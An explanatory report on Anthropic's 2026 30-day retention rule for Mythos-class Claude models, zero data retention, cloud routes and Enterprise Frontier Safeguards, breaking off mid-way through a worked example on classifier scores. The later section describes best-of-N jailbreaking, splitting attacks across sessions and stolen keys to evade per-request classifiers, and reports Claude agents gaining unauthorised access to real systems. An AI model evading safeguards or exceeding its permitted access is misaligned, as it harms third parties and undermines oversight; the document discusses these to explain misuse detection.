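# Anthropic's 2026 change to data retention for business customers

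## What happened to business customers' data before June 2026?

On 20 August 2026, Deborah Sophia of Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic would let business customers keep 30 days of their prompts to its most advanced models, and the models' outputs, on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic had not required 30 days of storage until June.

Anthropic is an American AI company. Claude is its family of language models, which businesses use for programming, document work and many other tasks. The Mythos class is the tier of Claude models that Anthropic considers capable enough to pose significant risks, especially in hacking and biology. Anthropic released the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. On 9 June it launched two more, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying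 model. Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that pass most requests about biology, and many about cybersecurity, to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to approved customers.

### What a provider can do with a prompt

Suppose a bank sends Claude a draft contract and asks for a summary. After Claude returns the summary, the provider still has the contract on its machines. It can delete the text at once or store it. Keeping customers' prompts and the model's outputs after answering a request is called data retention. The provider can also run software over the text to look for misuse, let an employee read it (called human review if the text was flagged), or use it to train the next model.

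A promise about one of these implies very little about the others. Customers probably ask most about training, which Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* ruled out by default for business products, unless a customer sent in feedback or otherwise agreed. Anthropic still stored most business customers' API prompts for up to 30 days. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs Bedrock, a service for using many companies' models. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock stored no prompts or outputs and no human had access to them, but an automated system still checked for abuse.

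Storage and human review come apart too. In AWS's *Data retention*, as it stood in November 2026, one setting forbids storage altogether, another accepts whatever storage the chosen model requires, and a third also permits AWS staff to read what AWS has stored. AWS even supplies a ready-made policy for organisations that can accept storage for abuse detection but cannot allow human review. (The price is that some models then refuse to run.)

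Safety classifiers do the automated checking. A safety classifier is an automated system, usually a separate AI model, that scores text for signs of misuse. At Anthropic, some classifiers can also stop the main model from responding. A classifier can score a prompt while the request is passing through, so a provider can scan a single request without storing it. The provider can still keep the score, which records a judgement about the prompt, even if it doesn't keep the prompt.

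### Zero data retention at Anthropic

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. As of 7 June 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* stated that customer data is "not stored at rest after the API response is returned". An API is the channel through which a customer's software calls the model. Data "at rest" is data in lasting storage, such as a disk, which excludes text held in a machine's memory while the model works on it.

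The same reading allowed Anthropic to keep some data derived from prompts for a short time. Prompt caching, for example, saves the model from reprocessing a long text it has just seen. To do this, Anthropic held numerical representations of the prompt and cryptographic hashes (fixed-length fingerprints of the text) in memory for a limited period. It did not store the prompt itself, and it counted the feature as compatible with ZDR.

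Customers had to request ZDR from the sales team, and Anthropic decided whom to approve. Each approval covered only one organisation, so a company that opened a second organisation under the same account had to have ZDR enabled again for that one.

Even for approved customers, ZDR covered only some of Anthropic's products. It covered the Messages API, which is the ordinary way for software to send Claude a prompt, and a companion API that measures the length of a prompt. It also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, if the customer ran it with a business API key or through an Enterprise plan with ZDR enabled. It did not cover the chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans, Claude for Excel, or the Workbench, a browser tool in which developers try out prompts. A law firm could therefore have ZDR for the software its engineers had built on Claude but not for what its lawyers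 typed into Claude's chat window.

Several API features also needed storage in order to work at all, and ZDR did not reach them:

- Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests to run later, came with 29 days of storage.
- Code execution, in which Claude runs programs in a container on Anthropic's side, left container data there for up to 30 days.
- Uploaded files stayed until the customer deleted them.
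- Transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, a service for long-running agents, also stayed until the customer deleted them.

Anthropic described using such a feature as "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement for that specific data". That seems fair, since requests queued for overnight processing have to be stored somewhere, but it left customers responsible for knowing which features their developers were using.

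Some exceptions applied even to a plain request through the Messages API. Anthropic could keep data where the law required it or to combat misuse. If its systems flagged a session as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic could store the prompts and outputs for up to two years. It also kept the results of its safety classifiers, whether or not a session was flagged, to enforce that policy.

Before June 2026, Anthropic already scanned ZDR customers' traffic and might store part of it for much longer than 30 days. Customers had no say in when that happened. A classifier could presumably trigger storage by mistake, and the terms did not state how confident it had to be. ZDR did ensure that Anthropic stored no copy of ordinary, unflagged prompts. That is valuable to a company worried about a break-in or a court order, because Anthropic has no copy of those prompts for anyone to steal or demand.

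HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, binds hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle patient data for them. Anthropic used to require ZDR of any customer that wanted to use its API under HIPAA. By June 2026, it had replaced that requirement with a separate arrangement in which it could keep patient data under encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of deleting it immediately. Anthropic was therefore already accepting secure storage as a substitute for ZDR for at least this one kind of regulated data.

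### The standard terms

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* described the terms for business customers without a ZDR agreement. The table compares these terms, as they applied to API traffic in early June 2026, with those for a ZDR customer.

| Kind of data | Standard terms | With ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and outputs | Anthropic deletes them within 30 days | Anthropic stores nothing after the response |
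| Prompts and outputs flagged as misuse | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
| Safety classifier results | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | Anthropic keeps them; its ZDR terms set no period |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Use for training | Not by default | Not by default |

The two columns differ mainly in the first row. Flagged material could be kept for two years under either arrangement, so customers who negotiated ZDR benefited only in how their ordinary traffic was handled, though that is nearly all of an honest business's traffic. The June rule therefore did not affect most customers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the change applied only to organisations that had ZDR, whether directly or through a cloud company.

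Chat products handled data differently because users expect to be able to return to past conversations. Anthropic kept saved chats until the user deleted them, then removed them from its back-end systems within 30 days. Companies on the Enterprise plan could also set their own retention period, as Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* explains. If a user sent feedback, such as by clicking the thumbs-down button, Anthropic could keep the associated data for five years.

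### The routes to Claude

All of this describes customers who dealt with Anthropic directly. Many businesses instead buy Claude through a large cloud company, often because they already keep their data there. Anthropic's ZDR terms did not apply to some of these arrangements.

In data protection law, the controller decides what happens to the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. In a direct contract, Anthropic treats the business customer as the controller and itself as the processor. If the customer goes through a cloud company, the processor may be another company, and the processor's storage is what matters.

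Amazon sells Claude through two products, Amazon Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock, AWS runs the models inside its own network, in accounts that the models' makers cannot enter, and is the only processor. Before June, AWS stored no Bedrock prompts, so customers had no need to ask Anthropic for ZDR. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the service and data is processed outside the AWS boundary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS lists both companies as processors for the platform and warns that its usual compliance certifications do not cover it. The platform's customers had the same retention terms as Anthropic's direct customers and could ask for ZDR in the same way.

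Google offered Claude through Vertex AI, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. As with Bedrock, Anthropic named the cloud provider as the processor and referred customers to it for the retention rules. Google's rules for Claude are less clear than Amazon's were. In *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, Google Cloud promised not to train on customers' data without permission, whichever model they used. It also explained how it might log prompts to look for abuse of its own models, and how customers could ask for an exemption. Unlike Amazon, it did not say outright that prompts to other companies' models were not stored. Google Cloud also makes the use of Claude on its platform subject to Anthropic's commercial terms.

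Microsoft's route, Foundry, worked quite differently from the other two, though it looked similar from the outside. In the preview version that customers had in June 2026, Microsoft handled billing and access, but the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* therefore put customers under Anthropic's own data terms, with ZDR available. Microsoft has since added a version that runs in its Azure cloud, but says that Anthropic still operates the models and remains the data processor.

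Whether a company's data was retained therefore depended at least as much on how it accessed Claude as on which model it used. If two firms sent the same prompt to the same Claude model on the same day, one through Bedrock and the other directly to Anthropic on standard terms, only the second firm's prompt would be retained.

### What an encryption key controls

Providers normally encrypt the data they store, scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. By default, Anthropic holds the keys to the data it stores. A customer-managed encryption key is one that the customer controls and can withdraw.

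Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes an arrangement in which the customer creates a key in its own cloud account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and gives Anthropic permission to use it. Anthropic encrypts the stored data with working keys, then encrypts those working keys with the customer's key. To read the data again, Anthropic has to ask the customer's key service to unlock a working key, and the customer's cloud account logs each request. If the customer withdraws its key, Anthropic can no longer unlock the working keys, and the data become unreadable.

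The protection has limits. Withdrawal can take up to an hour to take full effect, because Anthropic's systems hold unlocked keys for a while. It is also irreversible. The customer loses the data in that workspace too, and Anthropic has no copy of the key to recover them. In June 2026 the feature was available only in American data centres. It protected message content and attached files written after the customer had switched it on, but not the Workbench, audit logs or anything with a lifetime under 24 hours.

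Such a key doesn't protect a prompt while the model is answering it, because the model needs the prompt in readable form. It also doesn't determine whether Anthropic stores the text or for how long. As long as the permission stands, Anthropic can unlock stored text for any purpose that the contract allows, including a safety check. The customer gets a record of the unlocking and can end Anthropic's access. Before June 2026, a customer with ZDR on the Messages API had little use for even that, because Anthropic stored hardly anything apart from flagged sessions.

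## What did the source say in August 2026, and was it right?

The Reuters story of 20 August was a few short paragraphs long, and its news about Anthropic's plans came from one person, "a source familiar with the matter". The source said Anthropic would still require business customers to retain data for 30 days, but would let them keep it on their own cloud infrastructure. A new safety system would follow later in the year. Anthropic had been working on the change for months and was coordinating with over 100 customers, including Salesforce, to develop the system. The story did not name the system, give a launch date or explain how Anthropic would check data that it did not hold.

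Bloomberg reported the news first, earlier the same day. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* summarised Bloomberg's story, which also cited one unnamed source and made the same main points. Both outlets may have spoken to the same person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate sources.

Bloomberg's source said Anthropic had begun work on the new system before customers started to criticise the June rule, according to Techzine's *Anthropic lets companies store AI data in their own cloud*. Reuters did not have this detail. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic had expected resistance from the start, and pointed to a recent company report. In that August risk report, quoted in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic conceded that customers used to zero retention would dislike the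 rule, and that its business could suffer if other companies had no such rule. The report is poor evidence of what Anthropic expected in June, because the company had heard plenty of complaints by August.

### Who confirmed the plan

Anthropic did not immediately reply when PYMNTS asked for comment, but two of its employees did comment. *Anthropic Allows Enterprise Customers Own Storage of AI Data* (2026), an article from the trade outlet it-daily, reports that Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, confirmed the plan after Bloomberg's story appeared. The article does not quote him, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan he confirmed.

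Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that the monitoring would be "done via automated systems we provide to you", as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports. This went slightly beyond the Reuters story, because it meant that Anthropic would supply the software that does the checking. Anthropic or the cloud company runs that software, although "provide to you" might suggest that customers run it themselves.

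Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the system with CNBC in the last week of August, before the formal announcement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* paraphrases him as saying that it was meant to help keep Salesforce customer data private while Anthropic maintained its safeguards. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, was then promoting Claudeforce, a joint offering with Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Salesforce aims to be your enterprise AI harness, touts AIforce* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the product, whose main selling point was zero data retention. Amodei's remarks therefore support the source on Salesforce's involvement. None of the three men mentioned the 30 days in their reported remarks.

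### From June to December 2026

The launch and suspension dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The designation dates, when Anthropic formally listed each model as subject to the 30-day rule, come from its *Covered Models*.

- **9 June:** Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the 30-day rule took effect.
- **10 June:** News broke that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule.
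- **12 June:** Anthropic suspended access to both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic began restoring access.
- **19 August:** OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, its rival system.
- **20 August:** Bloomberg, then Reuters, reported Anthropic's plan.
- **Last week of August:** Amodei described the system to CNBC.
- **31 August:** Anthropic designated Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as covered models.
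- **1 September:** Anthropic launched those two models and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).
- **9 November:** Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as covered models.
- **23 November:** Anthropic opened the public beta of EFS.
- **4 December:** Anthropic's documentation still listed 30-day retention as a requirement for all six covered models.

The rule was ten weeks old when the Reuters story appeared, and the models had been offline for nearly three of those weeks. The "months" of work could therefore have started before the launch, or soon afterwards in response to complaints. OpenAI's announcement came only a day before the story, so it can hardly have prompted the project, though it may have affected when the news came out.

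### How the claims held up

The main tests of the source's claims are Anthropic's 1 September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and its technical documentation, which by early December described EFS as an available arrangement. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the beta.

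| Claim on 20 August | Announcement of 1 September | After the beta opened on 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will still require 30 days of retention | Mentions a "rolling window" but gives no number for EFS | Documentation keeps the 30-day requirement for covered models |
| Customers can use their own cloud | Yes, as an option | Yes, with Amazon or Google storage |
| A new safety system will arrive later in the year | EFS, due in phases from the autumn | Public beta, with Microsoft Foundry still to come |
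| Anthropic has worked on the change for months | Consistent with Anthropic's account | No new evidence |
| Over 100 customers are involved, including Salesforce | "More than 100 customers", with Salesforce named | No new evidence |

The source did well, and its claim about customers matched Anthropic's account almost word for word. Anthropic added that it had talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Those are Anthropic's own figures, but named companies took part publicly. One group that took part was the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Eight of its members spent months working with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

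The source's timing, "later this year", was also right if a public beta counts as a rollout. Anthropic had planned to support the clouds and storage services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, including Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. Two days after the beta opened, Pogorelec listed support for Microsoft's Foundry as "coming soon", so companies that buy Claude only through Microsoft were still waiting for the option the source had described.

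Bloomberg's extra claim, that the work came before the criticism, is harder to accept. In September Anthropic wrote that many enterprises had found it difficult to use models with data retention, and that it "therefore sat down with customers to design a solution", which puts the difficulty before the work. The two accounts could both be true if customers had objected in private before the public row in June, but Anthropic did not say when the work began. The claim also flatters Anthropic and comes from an anonymous source, which is a reason for caution.

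### Whether the 30 days survived

Anthropic's September announcement mentions 30 days only when explaining the June rule. For EFS, it refers to automated systems that analyse "a rolling window of traffic". In a rolling window, the oldest data drops out as new data comes in. A store of the last 30 days of prompts fits that description, but so would a store of the last ten or ninety.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies" and attributed this to Anthropic's post. That goes further than the post, in which Anthropic promises customers "their own encryption keys, access policies, and audit logging". None of these determines how soon a customer may delete the data.

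The documentation is clearer. As of 4 December, Anthropic stated there that the 30-day requirement "applies wherever Covered Models are offered". It presented EFS as the way for eligible organisations to use those models without Anthropic storing their prompts, but did not offer EFS customers a shorter period. This probably means that the 30-day requirement still applied and that EFS changes who holds the data during that time.

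The same documentation doesn't give a separate retention period for the customer's own storage, so the 30-day requirement there is inferred from the general rule, though the inference seems fairly safe. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the default period as "at least 30 days." If that minimum also applies to customer-controlled storage, a company could keep the data longer under its own policy, and The Stack's wording would be half right. Nothing in either document lets a customer delete the data after a week.

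Some customers have an exemption for now. On 1 September, Anthropic promised eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready, and it later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. It describes the offer as a limited-time arrangement that it can modify or withdraw.

### What the source left out

That temporary exemption is the biggest omission from the August stories. A reader of the Reuters report would have expected the June rule to stay fully in force until the new system arrived. Less than two weeks later, some customers had permission to use Fable without 30-day storage.

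The stories also missed several features of the permanent arrangement:

- **Human review:** Under the June rule, a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers could read flagged conversations. EFS lets customers choose fully automated monitoring, with alerts going to their own staff.
- **Separate choices:** Customer-controlled storage, customer-managed encryption keys and fully automated review are three options, and a customer can take any of them without the others.
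- **Who runs the monitoring:** On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.
- **Cost:** Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and for each read and write.
- **Lost features:** Under EFS, Anthropic's batch service refuses new jobs, and Claude Managed Agents does not run sessions.

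The source also overstated who would benefit. Sophia wrote of "business customers", but Anthropic offers EFS only to organisations it considers eligible. Other business customers can use the Fable models only under the standard terms, with Anthropic or a cloud company holding the data.

### Why the headlines disagreed

After the September announcement, Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, presented the change as a retreat. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* made a narrower claim that covered only Anthropic's own storage. Help Net Security's headline said the logs would stay in the customer's cloud. Techzine had already written in August that the important change was where the data was stored rather than how long it was kept.

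Much of the confusion comes from the term "zero data retention" (ZDR), which Anthropic now uses for two arrangements. Under the older contract term, which Anthropic's documentation calls "Legacy ZDR", Anthropic stores no prompts or outputs, and the customer doesn't have to store them either. Under "EFS ZDR", Anthropic still doesn't store them, but a copy goes to the customer's own storage for monitoring. A journalist who saw that Anthropic was offering ZDR on its best models, and who had the older meaning in mind, would naturally conclude that the retention requirement was gone.

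The temporary exemption also made "drops" partly true, because on 1 September the requirement no longer applied to eligible customers using Fable. But the exemption did not cover Mythos, which Willing's headline names too. Willing was more careful in the article, writing that EFS would "eventually" give customers the privacy protections of ZDR.

"Only the location changed" describes the lasting policy more accurately, although it omits the end of compulsory human review by Anthropic. TechRadar's headline is also right for customers who choose to store the data themselves. Even the location is unchanged for a business that is ineligible for EFS, or that has signed up for neither EFS nor the temporary exemption.

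## What did the June 2026 rule require?

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required that all customer prompts to Mythos-class models, and all outputs from them, be stored for 30 days, whichever company the customer bought the model from. Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements still covered Claude Opus 4.8 and older models, and only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were excluded.

A prompt here is everything the customer's software sends to the model. When a programming agent works on a company's code, its prompts include the files it opens, so 30 days of prompts can contain most of a codebase.

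Anthropic designates a model as covered when its capabilities, for example in scientific reasoning or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier models and create more risk if someone misuses them. Anthropic's list of covered models gives no test scores or other cut-offs, so customers can't work out whether the next model will be covered. The list has grown from the two models named on 9 June to six, including Fable 5.2.

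Anthropic and AWS describe the storage period in three ways: 30 days on Anthropic's help page, "at least 30 days" in its list of covered models, and up to 30 days in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The phrase "at least" sets no deadline for deletion, whereas Anthropic's standard API terms require deletion within 30 days. Deleting everything on day 30 would fit all three descriptions, and that is probably what happens.

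Anthropic said the rule was for safety, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. At launch, it promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. In its developer documentation, Anthropic makes a slightly weaker promise, not to train on the data "without your express permission". A customer can give that permission by joining the optional Development Partner Program.

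### What customers agreed to

The rule's contractual basis is Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement its main business contract. Section F allows Anthropic to store prompts, outputs and other data about a customer's use of covered models, and to check all of it for safety. It overrides any zero data retention (ZDR) commitment Anthropic has made.

Section F is much broader than the rule as Anthropic explained it to customers. It has no 30-day limit and doesn't restrict who may read the data or when. Those limits appear in help pages, which are easier to change than a contract, and Anthropic reworded the pages within weeks. Customers are still protected by their data processing agreement, the contract that governs how Anthropic handles data on their behalf, and large customers may have negotiated further protections.

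Section F also changed the terms for businesses that use Claude through Amazon or Google. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated that Anthropic's technology gave it no access to customers' content on those clouds. The newer version makes that statement subject to Section F. Under that section, Anthropic processes covered-model data from both clouds according to its own data processing agreement.

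### Who had to change anything

Anthropic was already storing most customers' conversations before the announcement. On consumer plans, it keeps chats until the user deletes them and then takes up to 30 days to clear them from its back-end systems, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. It also already stored prompts from businesses on standard terms. Section F applies to those businesses too, but they had no setting to change.

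The rule also affected companies that had not negotiated a ZDR contract. Bedrock customers had not needed one, and the storage and sharing with Anthropic reported in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) were both new for them.

Hospitals and other customers bound by HIPAA could use covered models if they had moved to Anthropic's newer arrangement, which relies on secure storage. They can use them through Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API and in chat on HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans. They can also use them in Claude Code running locally on those plans, but only if they do not have ZDR for Claude Code.

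### The settings on each route

The table shows what a customer without stored data had to do in order to use Fable 5, and who then held the data.

| Route | What the customer had to do | Who held the data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, bought directly | Turn on retention for a workspace | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Turn on retention for a workspace | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Change the retention mode of an account or project | AWS, though its June terms also provided for sharing with Anthropic |
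| Google Cloud | Turn on retention and permit sharing with Anthropic | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Create a separate Azure subscription | Anthropic |
| Claude Code with an API key or cloud login | Use a workspace or cloud account with retention on | Depends on the workspace or cloud account |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan with ZDR | Have the account's Primary Owner change the setting, or set up a separate test organisation | Anthropic |
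| Chat on an Enterprise plan | Nothing | Anthropic |

A workspace is a compartment of a customer's Anthropic account with its own API keys. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains the procedure as it stood in early December. An administrator picks a workspace other than the default one, selects 30-day retention and accepts Section F. The change normally takes effect immediately and applies only to later requests. Until the administrator makes this change, the API rejects any request to a covered model and returns an error message.

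Retention then applies to the whole workspace, including requests to older models that would otherwise have ZDR. A careful company would therefore create a workspace just for Fable. The administrator can switch retention off later unless the workspace uses customer-managed encryption keys.

Microsoft's customers had to make a similar separation, but between whole Azure subscriptions, because Anthropic tied retention on Foundry to the subscription. Microsoft uses subscriptions to group a customer's cloud services for billing and administration. A company with ZDR on its existing subscription needed a second one to use Fable.

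In Claude Code, developers whose organisation had not allowed retention would see the Fable models greyed out or missing from the menu. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* adds that Fable is never the default there, so developers would not switch to it by accident.

### Where the Amazon and Google data sat

In June, Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only after choosing a mode called "provider_data_share", which they had to set through AWS's API because there was no button for it. AWS documented that it would then share prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days. AWS warned in its launch post that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary", but Anthropic told the same customers that their data "stays in your AWS environment".

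Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, by the cloud security researcher Chris Farris, suggests that both statements could be true if the text stays in storage that AWS runs and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. This is plausible, and Section F would allow it, but Farris was guessing and noted that neither company had given customers a clear written answer.

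Few customers can have used the June arrangement in its first weeks, because on 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the new models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

AWS later stopped this sharing. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of AWS's announcement, describes a replacement mode called "aws_review", in which AWS keeps the data and its own staff do any human review. AWS had therefore switched by about the time Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September. It still accepts the old mode but no longer shares anything with model providers under it. It is unclear whether Anthropic received any Bedrock data before the change, and Section F would still allow the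 company to process such data.

By late July, Anthropic had changed "stays in your AWS environment" to "stays in AWS". The new wording is more accurate because AWS stores and processes the data itself, rather than keeping it in the customer's own AWS account. In early November, AWS described customer-managed encryption keys and storage in the customer's own account as planned features of EFS, which implies that the standard arrangement had neither. If a customer lets Bedrock spread requests across regions, AWS stores the data in whichever region handled the request, so a European company with that setting may need to check where its prompts are stored.

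Bedrock's setting is more selective than Anthropic's. A customer that permits review for Fable keeps zero data retention (ZDR) on Opus 4.8, even in the same project. AWS was less clear about this in June, when its documentation gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data AWS would retain. By November, AWS stated that it did not retain Opus 4.8 data in any mode.

Google's arrangement has the same ambiguity that Bedrock's had in June. Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days, and requires customers to enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's help page, meanwhile, states that the stored data remains in Google's cloud. Google may hold the text and let Anthropic examine it there, but the two descriptions don't settle how much Anthropic can see. (Google also offers a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, which follows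 the same retention policy as Anthropic's own API.)

### Who could read stored conversations

Anthropic's systems scan the stored data automatically, and most of it should never reach a human reader. Under Anthropic's June help page, staff could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers read these conversations using tools that blocked exporting, copying and downloading. A tamper-proof log recorded each access, and reviewers could not suppress the entries. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive logs of Anthropic's access.

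The wording had changed by 26 July, the date of a later version of the page, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

| Subject | Help page on 10 June | Help page on 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for human review | A flag for potential serious harm, or the customer's written request | A "controlled access path", with a flag for potential harm as an example |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | No mention |
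| Access log | Tamper-proof | Tamper-proof |
| Reasons to keep data past 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | An automated safety flag or a legal duty |

The July version gives customers weaker assurances. A flag no longer has to concern *serious* harm, and the phrase "for example" allows other grounds that Anthropic does not name. Anthropic has also dropped the sentence about tools, so customers no longer have its promise that reviewers can't copy text, though reviewers may still be unable to. But Anthropic now begins by stating that none of its staff can read the conversations by default, which is a little firmer than before.

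Anthropic made these changes at least three weeks before the first reports of its plan for customer-controlled storage, so they were not part of the September announcement. The October version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* kept the July wording on review and deletion. It dropped both earlier versions' link to a technical white paper on Anthropic's Trust Center, its site for security documents. Anthropic had referred customers to that paper for its threat model (the dangers to the stored data that it had planned for) and details of the privacy controls.

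On Bedrock the reviewers are now AWS employees, and AWS is inconsistent about what they can review. Its abuse detection page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but its data retention page allows review of Fable data "on any request". A bank's lawyers would presumably plan for the broader access.

### When Anthropic keeps data for longer

The two-year limit for flagged content comes from Anthropic's general policy and predates the June rule. Anthropic still listed it in early December, and its *Data retention policy* for the Slack app gives the same figure. Anthropic states no maximum retention period for data it must keep by law.

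The exception for covered models seemed narrower on the June help page, which applied it only to data that was "part of a safety investigation". An investigation suggests that someone has decided the case deserves attention. Under the July wording, an automated flag is enough, so a false alarm could keep an innocent prompt in storage long after day 30. Anthropic describes such cases as rare. The new wording may just bring the page into line with the general policy, which already allowed this. However, Anthropic's list of covered models still referred to a safety investigation in late November.

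### Who is still bound by the rule

As of early December 2026, the 30-day rule applied by default to everyone who used a covered model. A company without EFS or the temporary exemption had to either let Anthropic or its cloud provider store the data or stay on older models, where its ZDR agreement still applied.

Anthropic limits the temporary exemption to a customer's "own internal business applications". A software company that builds Fable into a product for other businesses needs separate terms with Anthropic before it can pass ZDR on to those businesses. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts the organisations it considers eligible, though others can apply through a form. Real-time safety classifiers still scan exempt customers' traffic.

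Anthropic has not published an end date for the exemption, but as of 4 November, AWS planned to give eligible Bedrock customers ZDR until 31 December 2026 and then store all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

Some exceptions may have been possible from the start. In mid-June, more than two months before Anthropic announced the exemption, AWS was telling customers who needed ZDR on such models to ask their account manager. AWS said it would decide each case with the model's provider.

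## Why does detecting misuse require stored data?

The 30-day rule is based on the claim that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Pogorelec explains that Anthropic's older safeguards for ZDR customers screen requests one at a time.

Anthropic made the argument most fully in its 1 September announcement. It has four steps:

1. Sophisticated attackers divide their work into many tasks, sometimes across several sessions and accounts.
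2. Each request can look harmless by itself.
3. A system that checks a request and immediately discards it cannot link it to the others.
4. The provider therefore has to keep requests long enough to analyse them together.

Cross-request monitoring means looking for misuse across many requests. Asking Claude to check whether a password still works is routine for an IT department. But an account that asks for the same check at fifty unrelated companies in a week probably doesn't belong to an IT department.

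A single request can contain a whole conversation, though, because software using the Messages API normally resends all the earlier messages with each new one. Anthropic tells ZDR customers to keep doing this when its API rejects a newer feature that keeps the conversation on its servers. A classifier can therefore score a long conversation as a whole without anyone storing it. The argument for storage applies to misuse spread across separate conversations or accounts.

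Best-of-N jailbreaking, one of Anthropic's examples, is weak evidence that detecting misuse requires stored data. As Anthropic describes it, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, at least one of 300 would succeed about 78% of the time. A filter that checked each prompt separately would miss the repetition, but a simple count of failed attempts would expose the attack about as well as a month of stored text. Many of the failures should also trigger a classifier, and Anthropic can already keep flagged sessions under zero data retention (ZDR).

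### Stolen keys and misbehaving agents

Anthropic approves each ZDR customer individually, but one reason it still wants to monitor them closely is that the person using an account may not be the customer. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes criminals who used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The thieves took the keys from customers, not from Anthropic, and their activity appeared under those customers' names.

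To notice that someone is using a stolen account, a provider has to know how the customer normally uses it. Some signs, such as a sudden jump in volume or a connection from an unfamiliar country, can be detected without the text of the prompts. The prompts matter more if the thief's traffic resembles the customer's in volume and location and differs only in subject, for example if a retailer's customer service account is used to probe other firms' networks.

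The other reason is that an AI agent may go beyond its instructions while working for an honest user. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits software flaws to get into a database it has no permission to use. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Checking the user's instructions would not reveal such a case, because the evidence is in the agent's actions, which may be spread over many requests. It is unclear whether stored customer data helped Anthropic find any of the three incidents.

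### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not describe Anthropic's actual classifiers.

Suppose a classifier gives every request a score. The scores of innocent requests vary around an average, and the standard deviation measures how widely they vary. Misuse requests score only 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, so the two groups' scores mostly overlap. The provider sets its alarm to go off for 0.1% of innocent requests, which puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the innocent average.

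When the provider checks one request at a time, the alarm catches only about 0.3% of misuse. Averaging many scores works much better because random highs and lows partly cancel out. Averaging *n* scores shrinks the random variation by a factor of √*n* but leaves the gap of 0.3 unchanged, so the gap becomes 0.3 × √*n* times the remaining variation.

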